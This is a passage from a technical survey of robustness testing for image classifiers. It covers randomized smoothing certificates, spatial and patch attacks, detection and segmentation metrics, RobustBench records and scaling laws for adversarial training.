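Many papers summarise their results with the average certified radius, which counts misclassified pictures as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that always outputs "ship" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures, and with 100,000 samples each of those has a certified radius of 3.8σ. Its average is therefore 0.38σ, or 3.8 when σ = 10. They also found that training methods which raised the average made networks less robust on hard pictures. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii avoids this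 problem.

### Using fewer samples

A tester who needs a certificate at only one radius can often stop early. Suppose the target radius is 0.5 and σ = 0.5, so p has to exceed 0.841. If 950 of the first 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound on p is about 0.92, which certifies the radius. If only 600 agree, the upper bound is about 0.65, so more samples would almost certainly be wasted. Only pictures between these cases need a larger sample. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) uses this kind of staged sampling. The tester has to divide α among the stages because each one adds a chance of error.

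*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often the tester checks them, so the tester can decide when to stop while still sampling. For tests without a target radius, *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) chooses the sample size separately for each image. This made certification more than three times faster and reduced the certified radius by about 0.05.

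These methods keep the statistical guarantee, but a method that replaces the samples with a prediction can lose it. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict how many noisy copies would fall into each class. If the prediction is too high, the radius is too large, and nothing in the procedure limits how often this happens. Such a network could still help choose which pictures should get a full certificate.

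*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from treating the network as linear around each image and calculating the effect of the noise. The noisy copies lie far from the image, where the linear approximation may be poor, so the method's certificates need a separate argument that they hold for the real network.

### The weakness in ℓ∞

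A change of ε in each of d values has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 from the example protects against changes of up to about 2.9/255 per value. For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so a radius of 3.0 protects against changes of up to about 2/255, half the usual budget.

To cover 8/255 on CIFAR-10, R must be about 1.74. The adaptive system from Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of images at a radius of 1.75. The seven-layer network in the previous section reached 35.49% at 8/255 with a deterministic verifier, though it was trained for ℓ∞ and was less accurate on unaltered images (57% against 71%).

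Several results from 2020 suggest that a different kind of noise won't solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that guaranteeing an ℓ∞ radius ε for every possible base classifier requires noise whose standard deviation, in nearly every pixel value, grows in proportion to ε√d. In large enough images, such noise hides the content. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise already has essentially the best possible dependence on d.

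*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that smoothing methods that use only the probability of the correct class under noise cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d.

The probability p alone doesn't determine the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary. For the toy classifier, that distance is 0.1, but smoothing certifies only 0.126/√2 ≈ 0.089. Another linear classifier, with weights of equal size on the two values, could have the same p and fail just beyond 0.089, so a certificate based on p alone has to hold for both. These limits don't apply to a verifier that uses the weights, because it can distinguish the two classifiers. Smoothing methods that collect more information about the base classifier could also avoid them.

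These results still allow useful ℓ2 certificates on large images. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 5/√d and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. But the bound multiplies this factor by a typical length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. The √d terms cancel, leaving a limit of about 5σ, and with 100,000 samples the radius can't exceed 3.8σ anyway.

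## Tests for other image changes and other vision tasks

A small norm is only one way to describe changes that leave an object recognisable. If a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel value changes by 1, the full range. This exceeds any useful ℓ∞ budget, although a person would hardly notice the shift. For changes that a small norm doesn't cover, the tester defines the permitted set by a few parameters, such as a rotation angle and two shift distances, or by a region that the attacker may repaint. Robust accuracy is defined in the same way, but a different search method may work best.

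### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. The angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift determine the altered image. A grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts has 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 combinations, few enough to try them all.

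They compared this grid with a gradient search, PGD. Rotating a picture interpolates between neighbouring pixels, and this interpolation is differentiable, so PGD can follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the shifts. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks.

| Attack | Queries per picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
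| One random change | 1 | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 400 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps of PGD did about as well as a single random change to the image. Trying ten random changes did better than PGD on all three datasets, with a fortieth of the computation. Restarts would help PGD, but random changes would be hard to outperform with so little computation.

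Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the shift for a few images and found many local maxima with low values. The angles that fool a network often form separate intervals, so a network might fail at 8 degrees, be right at 12 and fail again at 20. MNIST had fewer maxima, but it had large flat regions where PGD had no gradient to follow. But PGD runs in pixel space usually end at similar losses from different starting points.

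A grid search still doesn't prove robustness, because the network could fail between two neighbouring angles. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found grid search the strongest attack on rotations and shifts. In a subset of its experiments, a finer grid of 7,500 changes gave only slightly lower accuracy than the coarser grid, so the coarser grid seems to give a fairly tight upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

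Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, which could have caused the errors. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and training new networks on the bordered pictures. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Robustness to small pixel changes hardly carried over to rotations and shifts. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks had 6.0% accuracy under the grid of rotations and shifts, compared with 2.8% for an ordinarily trained network. On MNIST, ℓ∞ training lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. When an attacker combined rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ changes, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone.

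Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the grid to 58.9%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under the grid by less than 3 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised accuracy under the grid to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, but took roughly six times as long as ordinary training. For the best networks, voting over the predictions for several random rotations and shifts of each input brought accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

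### Proofs for natural changes

A verifier needs the permitted set in a form it can bound. Ladner and colleagues describe two VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks that represent this set differently.

MetaRoom tests classifiers on small camera movements in indoor scenes. Each scene is rendered over a range of camera positions, and the lowest and highest value of every pixel are recorded. The verifier must prove that the classifier is right for every picture within those ranges. This turns a movement with one parameter into a box with 5,376 dimensions. No camera position would produce most of the pictures in the box, so a counterexample may not correspond to any real movement, although a proof still covers the real movement.

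The best programs proved 93 of the 100 tasks and found counterexamples for 6. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, and the classifiers have only four or six convolutional layers. A larger movement would widen every pixel's range and make the box a much worse approximation.

In the other benchmark, a generative model takes an MNIST digit and a few control values and produces a slanted version of the digit, which a classifier then labels. The verifier bounds the two networks together and varies only the control values, so it no longer has to cover a box of unrealistic pictures. However, the proof covers only slants that the generative model can produce. Six programs solved all 72 tasks.

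### Patches

In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels in one small region by any amount but can't change the rest of the image. This is similar to the ℓ0 attacks described earlier, except that the changed pixels form a block. The attacker has to choose where to put the patch and what to put in it.

A 5 by 5 pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 picture has 28 × 28 = 784 possible positions and contains 75 colour values. For a fixed position, PGD can set these values anywhere from 0 to 1. Running 100 steps at every position would take 156,800 queries per picture. To use fewer queries, a search can try a few random patches at each position and run PGD only where the correct class's lead shrinks most, but it can miss a position where only a carefully chosen patch works.

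A printed sticker also has to work from different angles and in different light. The attacker can average gradients over these conditions, as EOT does for randomised defences.

A masking defence can rule out every position and every content at once. In this example, the defence uses 16 grey squares of 12 by 12 pixels, placed so that any 5 by 5 patch lies completely under at least one of them. It classifies a picture as follows:

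1. Classify 16 copies of the picture, each with one square covered. If all 16 give the same class, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each copy that disagrees with the most common class and cover a second square, trying all the squares in turn. If the class never changes, return that class.
3. If no copy passes this check, return the most common class from step 1.

To certify an unaltered picture, the tester checks that the network classifies it correctly with each of the 16 squares covered in turn and with each of the 120 pairs of squares covered. This takes 136 forward passes. If every prediction is correct, no patch of this size can change the defence's answer.

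This is because one of the squares must hide the patch. With that square covered, the attacked picture is identical to a masked copy of the original, so the network classifies it correctly. A copy with a wrong class can't pass step 2, because also covering the square that hides the patch brings back the correct class. If the most common class is wrong, the copy with the patch hidden gets a different class and passes step 2, because the patch stays hidden when a second square is covered.

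Like randomized smoothing, this proof works for any network, but it requires the network to classify the picture correctly with up to 28% of it hidden. It also covers only one patch of at most the stated size, so two stickers on opposite sides of the picture would fall outside the guarantee.

### Detecting objects and labelling pixels

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence. An attacker can make the detector miss an object, misclassify it, misplace its box or report an object that isn't there. The tester therefore has to decide which of these count as failures before choosing a loss.

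Average precision, the usual score for detectors, doesn't split into one pass or fail per picture, because the damage from attacking one picture depends on how confident the detector is about the others. The score ranks the boxes from all pictures by confidence and averages the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) at each correct box. Suppose two pictures each contain one object, and the detector finds them with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, for a score of 100%. If an attacker adds a false box with confidence 0.8 to the first picture, the ranking becomes correct, false, correct, and the score falls to (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%. A false box with confidence 0.5 would rank below both correct boxes and leave the score at 100%.

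Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. The simplest score is the share of pixels classified correctly, but testers also use mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, mIoU divides the number of pixels correctly assigned to that class by the number that belong to it in the prediction, the true labels or both. It then averages these ratios over the classes.

Take a picture of 100 pixels, with 90 of road and 10 of a pedestrian, and two attacks that each cause ten errors.

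| Errors | Pixels right | IoU, road | IoU, pedestrian | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten road pixels become pedestrian | 90% | 80/90 | 10/20 | 69% |
| All pedestrian pixels become road | 90% | 90/100 | 0/10 | 45% |

An attack that maximises the number of wrong pixels would treat these as equally good, although in the second case the pedestrian has vanished.

If PGD maximises cross-entropy summed over all pixels, the pixels that are already misclassified tend to dominate the gradient, because each pixel's gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. PGD can then make those pixels more wrong instead of causing new errors. Giving them less weight can counter this, but some may then return to the correct class.

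Combining attacks is also harder. For pixel accuracy, a tester can keep the attack that causes the most errors on each image, but can't combine errors from different attacks pixel by pixel, because a single altered image has to cause all of them. If the tester calculates mIoU from pixel counts summed over the whole test set, choosing each image's attack separately may not give the lowest score, because the best choice for one image depends on the choices for the others.

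VNN-COMP 2026 makes object detection simple enough for a verifier to handle by replacing the main part of YOLOv2, a well-known detector, with a much smaller network. The resulting detector divides a 52 by 52 pixel image into a 13 by 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total. A task counts as proven if, for every permitted change to the image, at least one box still reports the same object with a confidence above a set threshold.

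An object detector may find the same object with different boxes under different image changes. Suppose box A finds the object whenever the picture becomes brighter, and box B finds it whenever the picture becomes darker. At least one box then finds the object under every change, but a verifier that bounds each box separately over all changes can't prove this. It has to consider the boxes together or split the problem into cases.

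Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 tasks and found no counterexamples. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each proved 64. The property is weak, however, because a detector could meet it and still draw false boxes elsewhere in the picture.

### Why random changes answer another question

Some tests apply random changes to images and count how often the classifier fails. Like the random noise tests discussed earlier, they are a poor guide to the worst case, which even a large sample may miss.

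If all 3,072 weights of a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images have the same size w, random noise that moves each input value by up to ε changes the score with a standard deviation of about 32wε. If the correct class leads by 192wε, or six standard deviations, about one random change in a billion causes an error. Testing 10,000 random changes therefore has only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding an error.

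An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the score by 3,072wε. That is 16 times the change needed to reach the boundary, so moving each value by ε/16 is enough.

If the classifier is correct on all 10,000 random draws, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion failure, the tester would need about 3 billion draws. Randomized smoothing obtains worst-case guarantees from random samples, but only for the majority vote over the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an image.

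*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of test on 229 networks, covering seven datasets and ten architectures. The training methods include ordinary training, training on random noise and several kinds of adversarial training. For each network, it measures the average share of random changes to a correctly classified picture that leave it correctly classified, and the accuracy under four attacks, including AutoAttack. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 (just under 8/255) or 0.12 per value.

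| Training | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% |

The ordinary network withstands 97.6% of small random changes but has zero robust accuracy. AT-PR, a training method that searches for adversarial examples surrounded by many others, does slightly better on random noise than PGD training but takes about five times as long per pass through the training data.

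Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves resistance to random noise "for free", and they suggest that there may be little practical need for methods aimed at random noise alone. The noise columns overstate this benefit because they leave out pictures that the network got wrong before any noise was added. Multiplying the values in those columns by each network's accuracy on unaltered pictures gives a rough accuracy for the whole test set. With noise of up to 0.03, the ordinary network is right about 93% of the time and the PGD-trained one about 84%. With noise of up to 0.12, the PGD-trained network does better, at about 80% compared with about 45%.

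They defend the exclusion by arguing that a network that stays wrong under noise isn't meaningfully robust. This is a good reason not to count such pictures as successes. But one of the papers they quote in support says a misclassified picture should have a robustness of 0, which would mean keeping it in the average as a failure. For a user who expects only slight noise, ordinary training or training on noise seems the better choice here.

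### More training data and larger models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ImageNet classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. It used six groups of changes: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renditions of the same classes. None of the attacks used gradients or limited the norm of the changes. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified pictures that the model gets wrong after a change, averaged over the six groups.

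The success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so these two effects partly overlap. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.46 points, while that of model size fell only to 12.5. In the joint fit, increasing the training data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images accounts for only about 2 points.

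The individual results also suggest that the amount of data matters less than other choices. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected pictures, had the lowest success rate, 10.3%. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures did almost as well. The study can't isolate the effect of data amount, architecture or training method, because it covers only 36 models and they differ in all three.

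Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on pictures covered with geometric masks. The networks became robust to masks of other shapes and sizes but not to new colour schemes. As with ℓ∞ training and rotations, robustness to one kind of change did not reliably extend to another.

Six people sorted 25 pictures at each of four mask strengths into ten classes, to check that the masked pictures were still recognisable. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every strength. At the greatest strength, the best of the five models in this comparison got about 13% of the pictures wrong.

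The masks and corruptions came from fixed recipes and the colour changes were random, so none of these attacks adapted to the model. The trends therefore describe average performance under unusual conditions. A model with a 10% attack success rate in this study could still fail on nearly every picture under PGD, as the ordinary network in PRBench did under AutoAttack. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge that future work must test whether their trends hold under gradient attacks.

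## What attacks and proofs have measured

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rose from 44% for an early adversarially trained network to almost 74% in 2024. The table shows this rise, using the lowest robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for each network. In a name like WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the depth in layers and 10 is the width relative to a standard network.

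| Year | Network | Added training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real, unlabelled | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
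| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 71.07% that papers often quote as the record is from a 2023 entry. The last network in the table, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), still ranked first on the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026. But the leaderboard may be missing newer networks. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, recorded no change to RobustBench's code between the end of March and the end of August 2025.

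Much of the rise seems to come from extra training images. A WideResNet-70-16 with no added images reached 57.14% in 2020. The same architecture reached 64.20% with 1 million synthetic images, 66.10% with 100 million, and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator. Training methods also changed over those years, so the images don't explain the whole difference. But the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard without any added images, real or synthetic, reaches only 58.09%. The effect of synthetic images is easy to miss because RobustBench doesn't count them as extra data.

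### Re-evaluations of the leaders

By AutoAttack alone, the record would be 75.28%, set by MeanSparse. Developers insert this step into a network after training to remove small deviations of its internal values from their averages. Where the step removes a deviation, gradient attacks have little gradient to follow, so testers ran APGD with BPDA.

| Dataset, at 8/255 | Original network | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
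|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases the apparent gain turned into a small loss. In the three other pairs on the model list from Croce and colleagues, two on ImageNet and one in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, the version with MeanSparse is 0.3 to 0.6 points lower. RobustBench did not mark the two CIFAR-10 entries as potentially unreliable, even though AutoAttack had overstated their robust accuracy by 2.2 and 3.1 points. Its automatic warning depends on Square Attack, which evidently didn't find enough extra errors to trigger it.

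A 2021 defence added a neural differential equation to the 66.56% network. Its measured robustness fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, and adding adversarial examples made for the original network to the test was enough to cause the drop.

Networks with ordinary adversarial training hold up much better. For eleven of them, RobustBench lists a second evaluation that adds another targeted attack to AutoAttack. The added attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. Nobody has yet lowered the 73.71% figure on the leaderboard. The network with that score also uses ordinary adversarial training, so a large drop seems unlikely.

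### ImageNet and larger models

Progress on ImageNet at 4/255 has come mainly from larger networks, newer architectures and better training.

| Year | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 62.56% | 29.22% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | 68.46% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | XCiT-L12 | 73.76% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
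| 2023 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top entry uses a training method from *MIMIR* (2023). Before learning to classify, the network learns to reconstruct images from adversarially altered copies with parts hidden. A penalty limits how much information about the altered copy the network keeps in its internal representation, which should help it discard the attacker's change. The top entry leads the other Swin-L by 0.12 points, or 6 of the 5,000 test images, so the two are effectively tied.

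Within one family, larger networks have higher robust and ordinary accuracy. The model list includes four sizes of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, all from a single 2023 paper. From the smallest to the largest, which has about seven times as many parameters, robust accuracy rises from 49.46% to 57.70% and ordinary accuracy from 72.72% to 77.00%. The training method can matter even more than size. A Swin-B from 2022 has 38.30% robust accuracy, and one from 2023 has 56.16%.

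*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports the largest gain. It describes adversarial training of ViT-g, a very large vision transformer, on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion captioned images from the web. The network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack exceeded the earlier ℓ∞ record by 11.4 points, which puts it at about 71% if that record was the 59.56% in the table. RobustBench has no entry for this network, so the result deserves a little more caution than those listed above.

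The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training is easiest to see between models with the same architecture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.52% of ImageNet images correctly, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the list classifies 64.02% correctly and has 34.96% robust accuracy. The robust Swin-L is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but this comparison hides the loss, because a Swin-L with ordinary training would also be more accurate than a ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% accuracy with ordinary training and 92.16% in its most robust version, which was also trained on 20 million synthetic images.

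Some developers mix a robust network with an ordinary one to lose less accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, one such mixture, MixedNUTS, has an ordinary accuracy of 81.48%, 2.9 points above the top entry, and a robust accuracy of 58.50%, 1.2 points below it. Djilani and colleagues found that transfer attacks were unusually successful against a similar mixture, so the robust accuracy of MixedNUTS may be less certain than that of a single adversarially trained network.

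Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on some corrupted images, which tests on unaltered images don't measure. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness got between 22.0% and 38.8%. They note, however, that adversarial training helps on average across all the kinds of corruption in that dataset.

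### Robust and certified accuracy side by side

Certified accuracy is far lower at the same norm and budget. The certified figures below for the seven-layer and smoothed classifiers come from the two sections on proofs.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
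| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | seven-layer network (CNN-7) | 57.19% | at most 36.83% | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | five-layer network | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | – |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | – | – | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% | – |

The 36.83% for CNN-7 is correct only if every image on which the verifier timed out is safe. On ImageNet, the smoothing certificates described earlier reach only about half of the 4/255 budget.

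The gap between the best attack result at 8/255 and the certified accuracy of CNN-7 is 38.2 points. (Some newer networks have higher certified accuracy, which would make it smaller.) Let T₁ be the true worst-case accuracy of the WideResNet and T₂ that of CNN-7. The gap then has three parts:

73.71 − 35.49 = (73.71 − T₁) + (T₁ − T₂) + (T₂ − 35.49)

Part of the gap comes from attacks that missed adversarial examples, part from the difference between the two networks, and part from proofs that failed on safe images. The verifier timed out on 1.34% of images, so failed proofs can account for at most 1.34 points. Weak attacks and the difference between the networks must together account for at least 36.9 points.

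Most of the gap is probably a real difference between the networks. Weak attacks alone could explain it only if they had missed adversarial examples on half of the 7,371 images that the WideResNet still gets right. Nobody has a proof that rules this out for the WideResNet, but years of stronger attacks have barely changed the figures for networks of this type. Scionis and colleagues found that the results from their own ensembles differed only slightly from AutoAttack's in ℓ∞.

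When an attack and a verifier are run on the same network, T₁ and T₂ are equal, so the middle part is zero. RobustBench has one such entry, the five-layer network, which its developers trained to be easy to verify. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and the proofs cover 32.24% of test images, so weak attacks and weak proofs together account for at most 0.40 points, or 40 images.

The close agreement on the five-layer network is weak evidence about the WideResNet, which nobody trained to be verifiable. Weak proofs also indirectly affect which networks developers use. Developers accept a small network with 57% or even 45% ordinary accuracy because verifiers can't handle a WideResNet with 93.68%. In the formula, this effect is counted as part of the difference between networks. Both verifiable networks get fewer unaltered images right than the WideResNet gets right under attack.

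### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues studied whether more computation could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. FID measures image quality by comparing the statistics of synthetic and real images, and a score of 0 is a perfect match. With minor exceptions, each network trained on each image only once, so the results reflect the value of a new image.

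All the networks used adversarial training with ten PGD steps per image. The team then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B(1 + FID)^v/D^β + E(1 + FID)^u

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes the third, which is the floor. Better images lower the floor, which the fit puts at 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and at 0.48 for a perfect one.

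The constants came from 40 runs on the best images, and u and v came from runs with three other generator settings. The formula then predicted the losses well for two settings left out of the fit. It fitted the worst images (FID 35.54) poorly, so the team also tried a more complicated formula that covered all seven settings. That formula gave similar conclusions, with a floor of 0.52 for perfect images.

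A training run takes about 7,822 · N · D arithmetic operations, more than the usual estimate of 6 · N · D for a language model, for two reasons. First, adversarial training takes as much computation per image as about 27 forward passes, compared with 3 for ordinary training. The ten PGD steps take 20, the predictions on the unaltered image take 1, and computing the loss and its gradient takes 6. Second, a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image, about 145 on average if the formula is right.

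For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best network size N and number of images D. With perfect images, N should grow in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.48, and D to the power 0.52, so a developer with 100 times the computation should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave powers of 0.73 for N and 0.27 for D, because adding more poor images helps less.

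By this measure, the previous record holder, a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. Testing a smaller network also takes less computation per query. The formula suggests that a network half the best size needs only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

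They then trained the WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and mixed with real CIFAR-10 images. This took over 10²¹ operations and set the 73.71% record.

### How far the law can be trusted

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with perfect images. The team also puts human performance at about 90% and estimates that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024.

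These predictions go far beyond the data. By the compute formula, the runs used to fit the law took between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, a range of three orders of magnitude. The record network tested the law at about five times the compute of the largest fitted run. The human-level estimate is about four billion times the compute of the largest fitted run.

The plateau also depends on which formula the team used. Their simplest fit has no floor. For images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, which is below the floor of 0.56 that the formula above gives for the same images. The training runs don't go far enough to show which formula is right.

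The conclusion that scaling alone would take too much computation is more secure, because it hardly depends on the plateau. The 79-million-parameter network took roughly 2 × 10²⁰ operations. The record network took six or seven times as many and scored 2.1 points higher, a gain of about 2.6 points for each tenfold increase in computation. Even if gains continued at this rate, reaching 90% would take between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ operations, at least a million times more than the record network used. Two networks are weak evidence of a trend, but the estimate would have to be too high by several orders of magnitude for scaling alone to be practical.

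A better training method could change this, since the law describes one method and one family of networks. Earlier gains at a fixed architecture, such as WideResNet-70-16's rise from 57% to 71%, came with new methods and better images as well as more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues draw the same conclusion and call for more efficient algorithms and architectures.

Later evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. No CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench had passed 73.71% by April 2026, which is consistent with slow growth but could also mean that few developers submitted large networks. On ImageNet, the 11.4-point gain reported by Wang suggests that increasing scale still helped in 2024. Zimmerli and colleagues found in 2025 that model size mattered much more than the amount of data, whereas in the CIFAR-10 law the two matter almost equally. But they didn't use gradient attacks in their tests,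 so their results don't contradict the law.

### Images that no longer fit their label

A worst-case test assumes that no permitted change alters an image's correct class. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this assumption on the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the altered images, and the three people then classified the originals.

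On average, the people got about 64% of the altered images they saw right. If they got the other 7,371 altered images right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, which is the source of the claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their label. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

The attack caused only part of that 10%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, which implies that they got between 11% and 15% of the originals wrong. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. Roughly a third of the human errors would probably have occurred without any attack.

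The team's own count of invalid images is lower. They treated an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. About 39% of these were "deceptive", meaning that most raters made the same wrong choice as the network because the image now seemed to show another class. The rest were ambiguous, with no clear object.

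Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. However, the team looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. Some of the 7,371 images the network classified correctly may also be invalid, and removing those would lower its score. Researchers can't simply reuse the list of excluded images for other networks, because AutoAttack alters each image differently for each network.

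The sample is small and all three raters belonged to the team, although the team has published some of the images as an online quiz so that others can repeat the test. A larger problem for the comparison with human performance is that the raters saw images altered to fool the network, and nobody searched for changes that would fool the raters. Such a search might have lowered their accuracy further, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge. A network with 90% robust accuracy under an attack aimed at itself would therefore have passed a harder test than the raters did.

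For the same reason, the match between the predicted plateau and the human estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. The plateau describes future networks, each attacked directly, while the human figure depends on images made to fool one particular network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which images made to attack robust networks fooled people more often than images made to attack ordinary ones. If that trend continues, the human figure would fall as networks become more robust, and the two numbers would no longer match.

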